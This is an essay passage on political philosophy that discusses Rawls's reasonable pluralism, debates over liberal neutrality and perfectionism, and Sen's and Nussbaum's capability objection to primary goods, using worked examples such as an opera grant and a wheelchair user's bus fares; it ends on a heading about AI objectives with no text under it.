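Rawls seeks agreement only among reasonable doctrines. In the 1997 essay that the expanded edition reprints, he says the basic requirement for a reasonable doctrine is that it accepts constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. He does not try to persuade people who want politics to embody the whole truth as they see it. These people keep their rights, because the principles of justice also determine how far a society should tolerate unreasonable doctrines. But their rejection of the political conception doesn't count as an objection to it.

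If a doctrine must accept constitutional democracy to be reasonable, it isn't surprising that all reasonable doctrines accept it. The claim still has some content, since we can ask how many actual citizens hold reasonable doctrines and whether they also accept Rawls's conception of the person. A person can support free elections and religious toleration without believing that her ability to revise her ends is one of her highest interests.

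In *Political Liberalism: An Internal Critique* (1995), Wenar argued that Rawls had built more into his account than a consensus on just institutions requires, and had therefore excluded many believers who could have joined it. For example, in the 1993 lectures, Rawls expects reasonable people to accept the burdens of judgment as an explanation of religious disagreement. But many religions teach that their truth is open to anyone who seeks it honestly, and that unbelief comes from pride or sin.

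A woman might believe that unbelief is a moral failure, but also that God forbids anyone to force unbelievers into church. She votes, obeys the law and would defend her neighbour's right to be an atheist. She meets the basic requirement of 1997, since she accepts constitutional democracy. But she is not fully reasonable by the standard of the lectures, because she denies that her neighbour's disagreement is an honest difference of judgment. Her exclusion is a serious objection, since Rawls introduced the political conception to include people whose deepest beliefs are not liberal. He could admit her by no longer requiring citizens to accept the burdens of judgment. He would then need another reason why she should not use the state to promote what she regards as an obvious truth, though she already has one in her religion.

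In a letter to his editor in July 1998, Rawls wrote that religions based on the authority of a church or a sacred text can support a constitutional democracy, "except for fundamentalism". He counted much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam among them, and Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, which endorsed religious freedom in 1965. The case of Catholicism shows that a major religion can enter the consensus by changing its teaching. Catholics who already agreed with the council could welcome the change as a development of their faith, but those who held to the older teaching were left outside the consensus their church had joined.

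The letter also limits how far the consensus can support the list of primary goods. Rawls says that *Political Liberalism* is about a family of reasonable liberal conceptions of justice, in which his own theory has only a minor role. These conceptions all protect certain basic rights and liberties, give them priority, and ensure that citizens have adequate means to use them. A citizen can accept all of this and still reject the difference principle in favour of a guaranteed minimum income. The consensus may therefore support the liberties on Rawls's list, but it doesn't establish that the least advantaged should have as much income and wealth as possible.

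## Perfectionist objections and what neutrality can mean

Whether Schwartz's socialist can accuse Rawls's principles of bias depends on what neutrality requires, which philosophers define in several ways. Perfectionists go further and deny that the state should be neutral at all. They hold that it may promote ways of life because they are good.

Most people in liberal societies think that a government should not declare one church to be the true one. Neutrality is attractive because it extends this tolerance to every dispute about how to live. Arneson describes the idea this way in *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy*, although he argues against it.

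### Four tests for an opera grant

Suppose a city taxes each of its 100,000 residents 10 a year and gives the resulting 1,000,000 to its opera house. The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes four standards by which we could judge the grant. In slightly simplified form, they are:

- **Justification:** the state's fundamental reason for a policy must not involve a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good.
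- **Aim:** the state must not adopt a policy in order to make a particular conception more or less successful.
- **Effect:** a policy must not make some conceptions more or less successful than their rivals, unless other policies offset the difference.
- **Treatment:** the state's policies must not help or hinder some conceptions more than others.

The grant fails the test of justification if the council's reason is that opera is a finer art than the musical. But councillors often have several reasons at once. In *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, Lowry (2011) describes how to handle this. We set aside any support a policy gets from controversial claims about what gives life value, and see whether the remaining reasons are good enough. If opera visitors bring the city 1,200,000 in extra revenue, a grant of 1,000,000 pays for itself and passes, even if every councillor also thinks opera is the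 finer art. If they bring in only 300,000, the other 700,000 has to be justified by the belief that opera is special, so the grant fails.

An opera grant meant to attract tourists may still fail the test of neutral aims, because the council seeks its revenue by making opera more successful. On Patten's account only the final aim seems to matter, so the grant passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives a stricter version, which also forbids the state from pursuing a neutral end by promoting some permissible conceptions of the good over others.

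Patten thinks the tests of justification and aim count too many policies as neutral. A government might establish the majority's religion only to strengthen its own authority, with no opinion about whether the religion is true. Its justification and final aim would be neutral, yet an official church is a very clear departure from neutrality.

An official church does fail the test of effect, and so does the opera grant. Suppose the musical theatre costs 600,000 a year to run and covers this by selling 20,000 people one ticket each at 30. If cheaper opera seats draw away 5,000 of them, the theatre has to charge the other 15,000 people 40. But nearly every law has unequal effects. Freedom of religion, for example, disadvantages a dull sect that could keep its members only by force. Liberals don't think they owe the sect any compensation, so they cannot consistently accept neutrality of effect.

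Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which compares the state's inputs to different pursuits rather than how those pursuits fare. If a town lets any group book a field for the sport of its choice, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. A state can treat artistic tastes equally by leaving the arts to the market, by giving everyone a voucher for any kind of entertainment, or by funding many pursuits on comparable terms.

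| Policy | Justification | Aim | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only opera, as the finest art | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fund only opera, to attract tourists | Passes | Disputed | Fails | Fails |
| Fund many pursuits on comparable terms, because tastes differ | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Passes |
| Fund none of them, because tastes differ | Passes | Passes | Depends on the baseline | Passes |

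"Comparable terms" are harder to define than the cricket example suggests. Suppose the city divides 1,000,000 between opera, with 2,000 supporters, and football, with 20,000. Equal grants of 500,000 provide 250 per opera supporter and 25 per football supporter. Equal amounts per supporter leave opera with about 91,000, which may not pay for an orchestra. Each rule treats the groups equally in some sense, so we need a further principle to choose between the rules. Patten claims only that the right measure is clear in some cases.

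### What Rawls kept and what he gave up

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) argues that a liberal theory can give priority to the right without limiting itself to purely instrumental ideas of the good. A state that follows his principles may encourage political virtues such as fairness and toleration, because citizens need them to cooperate as equals.

Rawls gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable. No society has room for every way of life, and he agreed with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that every social world involves some loss. He also denied that his theory was neutral in its procedure. A procedurally neutral theory is justified without moral values, or only with values such as impartiality and consistency, and his ideal of citizens with two moral powers goes beyond these.

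Rawls kept neutrality of aim but defined it less strictly than Patten does. His version requires that citizens generally be able to endorse institutions and policies as falling within a public political conception of justice. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, reports another formulation, under which the state ensures that all citizens have an equal opportunity to advance any permissible conception of the good. Lehning thinks this satisfies the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's principle that people should have an equal ability to pursue and promote any ideal they choose. But Rawls's word "permissible" excludes the slave owner's ideal, and an equal ability to promote one's ideal would bring back neutrality of effect, since popular ideals are easier to promote.

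These distinctions gave Rawls a better answer to Nagel's charge that the primary goods favour individualists. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and persecuting others will disappear under Rawls's principles, and its members have no just complaint. Other ways of life break no rule but fail to attract followers. Rawls allows that we may regret their decline, but he thinks it is unjust only if the conditions that caused it were unjust.

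This answer is consistent, but it makes the question of bias depend on the question of justice. To decide whether the socialist has a valid complaint, we first have to decide whether the markets and property laws around her are just, which she has disputed from the start.

Rawls also came to apply neutrality to fewer questions. In *A Theory of Justice* he would have allowed the opera grant only if it helped secure the conditions of justice, or if those who wanted it paid in proportion to how much they benefited. Later he excluded perfectionist arguments only from constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice. Once these are settled, legislators may protect a wilderness because it is beautiful, and voters may spend heavily on the arts.

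Lehning describes the philosopher Peter de Marneffe's distinction between constitutional and legislative neutrality, which fits this change. Constitutional neutrality requires a neutral justification for the legal system as a whole, while legislative neutrality requires one for every law. An opera grant made because opera is noble violates only legislative neutrality, which the later Rawls does not require. But the distribution of primary goods is a basic question of justice, so he still cannot use perfectionist reasons to decide it.

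### Raz on autonomy and good options

Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) turns a liberal value, autonomy, against neutrality. A person is autonomous, roughly, when she shapes her own life through her own choices. The argument runs:

1. The state should protect and promote its citizens' autonomy.
2. Nobody can be autonomous without an adequate range of options.
3. Autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue good options.
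4. So the state should ensure that citizens have an adequate range of good options.
5. It cannot do this without judging which options are good.
6. So the state should not be neutral about the good.

If a town replaced its library, choir and football pitch with fifty betting shops, its residents would have more options, but few people would say that their freedom to choose was worth more.

Raz thinks many incompatible ways of life are good, so he does not want the state to impose one ideal. It can support both monasteries and mountaineering clubs. But he also thinks some conceptions of the good are worthless and demeaning, and that the state may curtail them. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Wall agrees that a liberal state should not be neutral and explains how an emphasis on autonomy leads to that conclusion.

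Patten replies that the argument justifies little intervention. Large liberal societies contain thousands of options without special support from the state. When some people lack good options, the cause is usually poverty or discrimination, and a neutral state can redistribute income or forbid employers to discriminate. If the opera house closed, residents would still have concerts, theatres and choirs, so their autonomy does not depend on the grant.

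Patten seems right about the grant, but his reply doesn't refute step 5. Somebody still has to judge whether the thousands of options include enough good ones, and counting them isn't enough, as the betting shop example shows. Rawls can instead reject step 1 if it makes autonomy an ideal for the whole of life, because his later theory treats the freedom to change one's aims only as a political status. Raz's argument is a stronger objection to liberals who derive neutrality from the value of autonomy.

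### Whether the reasons for neutrality go far enough

The American philosopher George Sher examined the reasons for neutrality in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) and concluded that they do not justify it. With its steps made explicit, this kind of objection is:

1. Defenders of neutrality appeal to other values, such as stable cooperation and protection from the abuse of power.
2. Those values could justify a ban on all non-neutral policies only if every such policy threatened them.
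3. Some non-neutral policies do not threaten them.
4. So those values do not justify the ban.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sher holds that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable cooperation and for preventing abuses of state power. It does not seem necessary, because a country with free elections, independent courts and a national opera can be peaceful and free. It is not sufficient either, because a government with no view about the good life may still close newspapers to keep order.

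Hurka (2021) argues in *Perfectionism* that although some perfectionists have been hostile to liberty, those who count autonomy or self-direction among the goods have a reason to protect it. So someone who fears an intolerant state can demand tolerance without demanding neutrality.

Larmore's argument would justify a wider ban. He argues that respecting people means treating them as beings who can think and act on reasons, so if we coerce them, our political principles must be as justifiable to them as to us. Since reasonable people reject each other's conceptions of the good, we have to set these aside and argue from common ground. This argument seems to apply to the opera grant, because residents must pay the tax. Gerald Gaus, another defender of neutrality, holds that political power is always coercive, even on questions much less basic than constitutional ones. *Liberal Neutrality and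 Moderate Perfectionism* replies that the coercion behind moderate perfectionist policies is indirect, and that a state can justify it.

Steven Wall, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that Larmore's argument may confuse respect for persons with respect for their opinions. A doctor who gives a patient good reasons to abandon a quack remedy respects her ability to reason, though not her belief in the remedy. A state that explained why it thought opera valuable could claim to respect its citizens in the same way. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answers that some doctrines are so deeply part of people's search for meaning that a government that denigrates them also marks their believers as less worthy.

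This is a good answer for religion, but a weaker one for someone who merely prefers musicals, unless they are central to who she is. Wall also thinks defenders of neutrality struggle to say which beliefs deserve respect. If a belief must survive new evidence and critical reflection to deserve respect, then respecting it is a way of respecting reasoning, but many people's conceptions of the good will not qualify, perhaps including that of an astrologer who plans her life by the stars. If sincerely looking for meaning is enough, hers does qualify, but her ability to reason no longer explains why.

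In 2010, Wall proposed a narrower principle of neutrality that a perfectionist can accept. When reason cannot rank two ideals of the good as better or worse, and both have followers in a society, a state that promotes the good should support them even-handedly. For example, if opera and jazz are equally worthwhile, the city should not fund only opera, but it may still favour both over betting shops. The principle offers little to the man who counts blades of grass, unless reason cannot rank his life below a musician's.

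Rawls also opposed ranking lives because he thought it would damage citizens' self-respect, and the man who counts grass might well lose some of his if the state announced that he was wasting his time. Wall answers that people may have an interest in merited self-respect, meaning that they want their lives to be worthwhile and not only to feel that they are. That may be true, but the state cannot give the man merited self-respect by telling him that he hasn't earned it. It would have to help him find something better to do, which Rawls's example rules out.

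### Disagreement about justice

Rawls's later case for neutrality about the good begins from reasonable disagreement. Quong (2005), in *Disagreement, asymmetry, and liberal legitimacy*, sets out the asymmetry objection to this approach:

1. Reasonable people disagree about the good life.
2. They also disagree deeply about justice.
3. Political liberals allow the state to act on contested principles of justice.
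4. So they cannot forbid it to act on conceptions of the good merely because these are contested.

Step 2 is hard to deny, and Rawls came to treat his own theory as one of several reasonable liberal conceptions of justice. Gaus accepts the parallel and requires that every reasonable person have reason to prefer a principle of justice to all the alternatives. Quong replies that people agree this much only on abstract ideas, such as that everyone should have a fair share, and these ideas cannot settle what a tax rate should be.

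Fowler and Stemplowska (2014) explain in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* that Quong's own solution relies on a difference between two kinds of disagreement. In one example, Tony and Sara disagree about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony appeals to religious freedom and Sara to equal opportunity, but each recognises the other's value. Quong calls this justificatory disagreement, and he thinks whoever loses a fair vote can reasonably be expected to accept the result. In another example, Sara and Mike disagree about recreational drugs. Mike appeals to the word of God, while Sara is an atheist who thinks only harm to others can make an action wrong. They share no premises that could settle the matter, so Quong calls their disagreement foundational and thinks neither may coerce the other on that basis. He holds that reasonable disagreements about justice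 are always justificatory, while those about the good are almost always foundational.

Fowler and Stemplowska reply with a dilemma about how much people must share for their disagreement to count as justificatory. Suppose Alice thinks that privacy at work is a political value and Rob denies it. If they must accept all of each other's values, their dispute about justice is foundational, and the state may not act on Alice's view. If they need only share a belief in freedom, equality and fairness, the state may act on her view, but Rob has been given little reason to accept a result based on a value he rejects, except that the vote was fair. People who disagree about the good can also share those beliefs, and could agree to vote on the rest.

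Quong might answer that public arguments must give every relevant political value a minimally acceptable weight. But Sara may object more strongly to the weight Tony gives to religious freedom than to a religious premise in another person's argument. If she does, it is unclear why she should accept Tony's victory and not the other person's.

The dilemma seems hard to escape. Quong is right that an argument from shared values is easier to accept than an argument from scripture, but this is a matter of degree and does not separate justice neatly from the good. For example, two music lovers who disagree about whether opera or jazz deserves the larger grant may share nearly all their standards. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* goes further and argues that people can reasonably disagree about reciprocity, the commitment that underlies Rawls's principle of legitimacy.

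### Starting from equality or fairness

Liberals can avoid the asymmetry objection if they do not derive neutrality from disagreement. Dworkin argued in The New York Review of Books in January 1983 that neutrality about the good life follows from a prior commitment to equality. He was reviewing Ackerman's attempt to derive a whole theory of justice from neutrality alone.

In one of Ackerman's examples, two settlers on a new planet, Manic and Depressive, begin with equal shares. Manic works hard, grows rich and wants to leave his fortune to his child. Ackerman thinks neutrality rules out the bequest because Depressive's child would start life with less. Dworkin replies that Manic can claim a right to dispose of what he has fairly earned. This claim is controversial, but it does not imply that Manic or his way of life is better than anyone else's, so neutrality about the good cannot show that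 it is wrong. Neutrality about justice would rule out the claim, but it would also rule out liberalism, which is itself a controversial theory of justice.

Dworkin thinks liberals should argue that enforcing any theory of how to live, even the best one, fails to treat citizens with equal respect. On this view, the state may take sides about justice because its neutrality about the good already depends on a view of justice, which means that neutrality is not value-free. A perfectionist can accept equality but argue that the state shows equal concern by helping every citizen live well. The two sides then disagree about what respect requires.

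Patten also derives neutrality from a value that is not neutral. He thinks people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold, and perfectionist policies can deny them this. Suppose the council is right that opera is better than musicals. The 5,000 people who switch are better off, but the 15,000 who do not switch pay the same tax, get nothing from it, and now pay 40 for a ticket that used to cost 30. Sher has argued that such burdens disappear as people adopt the better way of life, but Patten answers that hardly any policy will persuade everyone.

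Patten argues that the state has a reason not to make the grant, but other reasons can outweigh it. He accepts that a small subsidy may be defensible if opera would otherwise vanish. This concedes a good deal, since few perfectionists want more than the occasional policy of this kind. But he also avoids Sher's objection, because he never claims that all such policies are wrong. Neutrality of treatment remains defensible as a reason that can be outweighed, and neutrality of aim remains defensible as Rawls's rule for constitutional questions.

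Neither helps the socialist much. Equal treatment may satisfy people who only want to farm together, since the law can allow both common and private farms, but the socialist needs her neighbours to give up wages too. Neutrality of effect would support her complaint, but Rawls and Patten both reject it.

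## The capability objection

In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford in May 1979, the economist Amartya Sen argued that two people can hold the same primary goods and one may still be able to do far less with them. This problem would remain even if everyone lived in the same way. Sen (1979) concluded that Rawls uses the wrong measure of people's advantage.

Sen thought Rawls's list was too far from what matters, because it records what people have and not what they can do with it. Rawls could come closer only by saying which of the things people can do matter, and then more people could accuse him of favoring some ways of life over others. Nagel and Schwartz had already made that accusation, which gave him a reason to assume less about what is good for people, while Sen's objection gave him a reason to assume more.

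### Three ways to divide an income

Sen's main example is a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any income as another man, a "pleasure-wizard". Utility here means pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. Suppose the two men have an income of 100 to divide, and an income of x gives the disabled man √x units of utility and the pleasure-wizard 2√x. Three standards then recommend three divisions:

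| Standard | Disabled man: income (utility) | Pleasure-wizard: income (utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total utility | 20 (4.5) | 80 (17.9) |
| Equal utility | 80 (8.9) | 20 (8.9) |
| Difference principle | 50 (7.1) | 50 (14.1) |

A utilitarian gives the disabled man less income than the pleasure-wizard, because extra income produces more utility for the pleasure-wizard until he has four times as much. The disabled man therefore gets less income and also less utility from each unit of it. Sen claims only that utilitarians must accept this result when a disabled person gets less utility from extra income, not that every disabled person does. Under the difference principle, the disability doesn't affect how the income is divided. Equal shares of a fixed sum give the person with the least as much as possible, so both men get 50.

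Equal utility seems to handle the case best, but Sen then supposes that the disabled man has a jolly disposition, or expects a reward in the afterlife, and so is as satisfied as the pleasure-wizard when their incomes are equal. In the example, his temperament would have to add about 7 units to his utility. A government that equalises utility would give him nothing extra, although he still has trouble moving about.

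If we think he still has a claim to help, neither his satisfaction nor his share of goods explains why. Sen argues that he has this claim because he lacks a "basic capability", the ability to do a certain basic thing. Other basic capabilities include being able to meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in community life.

Sen accuses Rawls of "fetishism" for treating goods as if they were themselves a person's advantage. Sen thinks advantage is a relation between a person and her goods. He presents his proposal as an extension of Rawls's approach, since Rawls also valued primary goods for what people can do with them. If people were very alike, it would hardly matter whether we measured their goods or what they can do with them. But people's needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so the problem isn't confined to a few hard cases.

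### From goods to capabilities

In Sen's later terminology, a functioning is anything a person does or is, such as travelling to work or being well nourished. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, real freedom requires having everything needed to achieve the functioning if one wishes to, not just formal permission. A rich woman who fasts and a poor woman who cannot afford food may be equally undernourished, but only the rich woman has the capability to be well nourished.

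Sen gave these ideas a notation in his book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Let xᵢ be the bundle of goods that person i has. The function c converts goods into their useful characteristics, as bread provides nourishment and a bicycle provides transport. The function fᵢ is one way in which this person can use those characteristics. Her functionings are then:

bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

She could have chosen other goods or used the same goods differently. If Xᵢ is the set of bundles she could obtain and Fᵢ is the set of ways in which she is able to use them, her capability set is:

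Qᵢ = {fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) : fᵢ ∈ Fᵢ and xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ}

This set contains every combination of functionings that is open to her. Her actual life is one of them.

Suppose Nora and Ruth each have an income of 100 a week and spend 50 of it on food and heating. Each needs to make ten journeys a week to hold a full-time job. Nora takes the bus, which costs 2 a journey. Ruth uses a wheelchair and the local buses have no ramps, so she has to take an adapted taxi, which costs 6 a journey.

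| | Nora | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly income | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of ten journeys | 20 | 60 |
| Left for food, heating and everything else | 80 | 40 |
| Most journeys possible after paying for food and heating | 25 | 8 |

The two women could buy the same things, so X is the same for both. But Nora can turn a bus ticket into a journey and Ruth cannot, so F differs. Nora's capability set includes eating properly and going to work five days a week, while Ruth's does not. Rawls's index gives them the same score because it is based only on their goods and what every citizen needs.

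A conversion factor is anything that affects what a person can do with her goods. Ruth's impairment is one, and the missing ramps are another. If the bus company fitted ramps, her journeys would cost 2 and she would have the same options as Nora in this example, without any change to her body or income. Social customs can also be conversion factors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen often cites Adam Smith's analysis of relative poverty, in which a country's wealth and norms affect which goods count as necessities.

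### Special needs and expensive tastes

Kenneth Arrow had already raised the problem of special needs in his 1973 review of Rawls, objecting that income and wealth cannot fairly account for differences in people's needs and preferences. Rawls replied in his 1982 essay, in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, and treated needs and preferences separately.

To illustrate different preferences, Rawls compares a man who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He argues that citizens are responsible for their preferences, and that it would be unfair to give frugal people less to spare others the consequences of their lack of foresight or self-discipline. Sen also sees it as an advantage of primary goods that nobody gets a larger income for needing champagne and caviar. But Rawls's answer assumes that people can revise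 their preferences in the light of what they can expect, and Ruth still couldn't get onto the bus if she changed hers.

Rawls therefore needed another answer for Ruth. In 1975 he had warned that hard cases can distract our moral perception by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen replied that hard cases do exist, and that leaving disabilities out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

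In 1982 Rawls put special medical needs aside and assumed that all citizens have physical and psychological capacities within a normal range, because he thought the first problem of justice concerns people who can cooperate fully over a complete life. He suggested that legislators could decide how much to spend on these citizens' ordinary medical needs once they know how often people fall ill and what conditions in their society are like. He thought this solution, if it worked, might be extended to hard cases, but said that if it failed even for the normal range, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned. In a footnote, he conceded that special needs would require a different or more comprehensive notion than primary goods, and that Sen's index of basic capabilities might serve as "an essential complement".

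This seems a reasonable way to deal with illness and accidents. Anyone may break a leg, so citizens can treat medical care as a form of insurance, usually meant to enable people to work and take part in public life again. Medical care helps Ruth less, because no treatment will enable her to walk onto a bus. Legislators also still need a way to make the decision left to them. If they are choosing between ramps and cheaper taxis, they have to ask what Ruth could do in each case, and they can't learn that from her share of primary goods.

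The German philosopher Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, defends primary goods against Sen but thinks Rawls's own method supports Sen. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, he points out that the parties in the original position want the people they represent to succeed in their aims. Success depends on health and talents as well as goods, so a party who might turn out to be either Nora or Ruth has reason to choose a rule that compensates Ruth. Rawls avoids this result by assuming that everyone falls within the normal range. But people within that range still differ in health, energy and intelligence, so the argument still has some force. Pogge avoids the argument by rejecting the original position, because it evaluates institutions only by the shares people end up with, not by how the institutions produce those shares.

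Rawls later argued that a capability standard must take a position on the value of people's ends, whereas primary goods are means to almost any end. Sen denied that a capability standard must do this, and Pogge agrees with Sen. Being well nourished and able to move about is useful for almost any way of life, just as money is. A list of goods can also favor some ends over others, for example if it includes access to performances of Verdi. So whether a capability standard is more controversial than a list of goods depends on which capabilities it includes.

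### Nussbaum's list

A capability set includes abilities that few people would deny are important, such as eating and getting about, but it also includes singing in a choir, owning a racehorse and insulting one's neighbours. Someone has to decide which of these concern justice. Sen admitted in his 1979 lecture that combining capabilities into an index is a serious problem, comparable to the one Rawls faced with primary goods. He thought people's preferences would settle some comparisons, and that the rest would depend on conventions that vary between societies.

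Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, agrees with Sen that capabilities are a better guide to justice than utility or resources. But she finds his appeal to freedom too vague, because some freedoms limit others, and some are trivial or even bad. An employer who is free to dismiss pregnant women, for example, limits the freedom of the women who work for him. She therefore thinks a theory of justice must specify a definite set of capabilities.

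Her list has ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes these as entitlements without which no society can claim to be even minimally just. Each combines "internal formation with external possibility". To be capable of free speech, for instance, a person needs enough education to form opinions and a government that lets her express them. Nussbaum (2005) compares the entitlements to human rights, and *Law and political entitlements* treats the list as a source of principles that a nation's constitution can make more concrete.

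Nussbaum now says her approach is political and not perfectionist, although the list looks like a theory of the good life and she once presented the approach in Aristotelian terms. The list covers only a minimum, and in most cases it requires the state to make a functioning possible, not to make people choose it. A monk who fasts and never votes loses nothing by having the right to vote and enough food available. Nussbaum (2014) says the capabilities leave room for people to pursue flourishing as their own religious or secular doctrines define it. She hopes people with different doctrines can all endorse the list, much as Rawls hoped they could endorse his political conception.

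This answers the charge that Nussbaum wants the state to impose one way of life, but versions of the earlier objections to Rawls apply to her too. Her capability of practical reason includes being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the planning of one's life, which is very close to the second of Rawls's two moral powers. A believer who cares more about faithfulness than about revising her aims can object to it as before, and so can the old conservative. Nussbaum can reply, as Rawls did, that she uses only a political ideal of the person, but the reply has the same limits for her as for him.

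Pogge calls the list thoughtful, though he expects some items to surprise people, such as opportunities for sexual satisfaction and the ability to experience justified anger. His main complaint is that agreeing on a list is only a start, because people must also agree on how to measure achievement in each capability, how much weight to give each one, and how to value a person's natural endowments as a whole.

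Nussbaum's minimum reduces the problem of weighting capabilities because everyone has to reach an adequate level of each one, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. More play for the rich, for example, does not make up for hunger among the poor. But a government that cannot bring everyone up to all ten minimums still has to decide whom to help first.

### Sen's refusal to fix a list

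Sen prefers to leave the selection and weighting of capabilities to public discussion. *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen 2004) argues that different purposes, such as measuring poverty or assessing human rights, may need different selections of capabilities. For example, officials responding to a famine need to know whether people can feed themselves, while officials reviewing a school system need to know what pupils can read. Sen also rejects a "fixed and final" list for every purpose, because our understanding of what matters can improve.

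This approach lets citizens decide matters they might resent leaving to a philosopher. But the people with the fewest capabilities may have little influence on the discussion. If Ruth can't get to the meeting, the others may not think of ramps, and women who have learned to expect little may not ask for more. A public discussion also works well only if people can read, speak freely and attend, so they need some capabilities before it starts. Nussbaum could fairly say that at least these capabilities shouldn't depend on the discussion's outcome.

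Sen's other response is to accept only the comparisons that hold under every reasonable set of weights. Pogge replies that this partial ranking is not enough for designing institutions. It may show that Ruth is worse off than Nora, but a tax office has to know how much to pay Ruth and collect from others. He thinks Sen has mainly proposed a new language. Pogge agrees that citizens should decide democratically, but he asks why Sen, who has thought about the matter for so long, should not propose a definite standard for them to discuss.

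Pogge's criticism of the United Nations' Human Development Index shows how hard it can be to turn capabilities into a number. Sen helped to design the index, though he and Nussbaum regarded it only as a step towards an adequate measure. In the version Pogge examined, from 2002, each part is a score from 0 to 1:

index = ⅓ life expectancy + ⅓ education + ⅓ income per head

The education score combines adult literacy with enrolment in schools and universities. Pogge objects that enrolment and income measure resources, and that national averages hide who is deprived. A country where half of the people can expect to live to 30 and half to 70 gets the same score for life expectancy as one where everyone can expect to live to 50. A government that wants to raise its score would do best to spend its money on the people whose lives are cheapest to extend and who are easiest to teach to read. It would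 have little reason to help people with disabilities, whose situation led Sen to propose capabilities. The United Nations has since revised the formula and added a version that adjusts for inequality. The flaws Pogge found came from how the index added people together, so they don't count against capabilities as such. But they show that choosing to measure capabilities settles very little until someone also decides how to combine them.

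### Resources as a public standard

Pogge thinks Sen exaggerates the difference between measuring capabilities and measuring resources. Sen lists five reasons why people with equal incomes can have unequal lives: families divide their income unequally, customs differ, some societies have more crime or disease, climates differ, and people differ physically. According to Pogge, a good measure of resources can allow for the first four. It can count each person's share of the family income, compare their income with their neighbours', include public safety and health, and subtract the usual local living costs. Someone who earns $910 a month selling fast food in Alaska is worse off than someone who earns $900 doing the same work in San Diego if warm clothes and heating cost the Alaskan more than the extra $10. Pogge admits that Rawls and others had paid too little attention to such costs.

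A measure of resources can also help Ruth. If the town pays for buses that she cannot board, it excludes her from a service that other citizens enjoy, and she can demand ramps without asking for compensation for her impairment. Pogge thinks ending such unjust exclusion would often bring the progress that capability theorists want. The remaining dispute is about people who could still do less after a society had removed every unfair barrier. Capability theorists think justice entitles these people to extra resources, and Pogge disagrees.

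One of his reasons is that principles of justice have to work as a public standard, and officials often can't observe people's endowments. A man who produces goods worth $20 an hour could be working at half his capacity or a fifth of it, depending on whether the most he could produce is $40 or $100. Nobody can easily find out which, and if the state paid more to less talented people, he would have a reason to hide his talents. Income and hours of work are much easier to check. Rawls had similarly asked for standards that citizens can apply publicly and, if possible, easily.

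This argument is strong against a plan to measure everyone's talents, but weaker against Ruth's claim. It is easy to check that she uses a wheelchair, that the buses have no ramps and that a taxi costs 6. Some primary goods, such as the social bases of self-respect, are much harder to measure.

Pogge also thinks that compensation insults the people it is meant to help. Everyone has limitations, so to show that others owe her something, a person would have to say that her natural endowments are worse than theirs overall. He asks whether we can really say this of Stephen Hawking, who had a motor neuron disease and extraordinary gifts as a physicist. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had proposed a short list of the capabilities people need to escape oppression and function as equal citizens. Pogge objects that even a state that followed her proposal would have to send letters telling some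 citizens that their inferior endowments entitle them to special benefits.

The objection counts against any theory that ranks whole persons. It seems less damaging to a theory that sets a separate minimum for each capability, because Ruth then has to claim only that she can't get to work, and the state doesn't have to judge whether she is better or worse endowed than Nora overall. She might still dislike having to prove her impairment to an official, but people who claim sick pay or a disability pension already have to do that.

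A harder problem is how much the capability approach would require people to do for others. In one example, six people live on a barren island, and one of them needs 50 per cent more food than the others because he has a high metabolic rate. Producing the extra food takes six hours of work a day, so he says that justice requires each of them, including himself, to work an extra hour. Pogge finds this claim implausible. He thinks decent people would make sure that the man had enough to eat, but out of solidarity, not because he has a right to their labour. He argues that if it were a matter of justice, society would have to keep spending on the people with the greatest shortfalls as long as any further improvement was possible. *Pogge -vs- Sen on Global Poverty and Human Rights* examines this charge that capabilities create open-ended duties.

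Many people will think the man on the island does have a right to enough food, and calling it solidarity seems to leave him dependent on the others' good will. But Pogge is right that a capability theorist needs to say where the duty ends. In Ruth's case, the answer depends on which capability counts. If she only has to be able to eat properly and hold a full-time job, she needs 110 a week, 10 more than she has. If she has to be able to make 25 journeys after paying for food and heating, as Nora can, she needs 200. The town then has to agree how much travel justice requires. Nora may think ten journeys are enough, and Ruth may point out that Nora has never had to manage on ten.

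Equal incomes would not require the town to settle this, but they ignore Ruth's fares. A short list of basic capabilities takes account of the fares and requires agreement only on a few abilities that nearly every way of life depends on. In 1982, Rawls suggested roughly this role for Sen's index, as a supplement to primary goods for people with special needs. A longer list can respond to more of what makes people's lives go badly, but it also requires agreement on the importance of play, critical reflection or contact with other species. Rawls turned to primary goods because he did not expect that much agreement.

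## AI objectives that aim at human power and options

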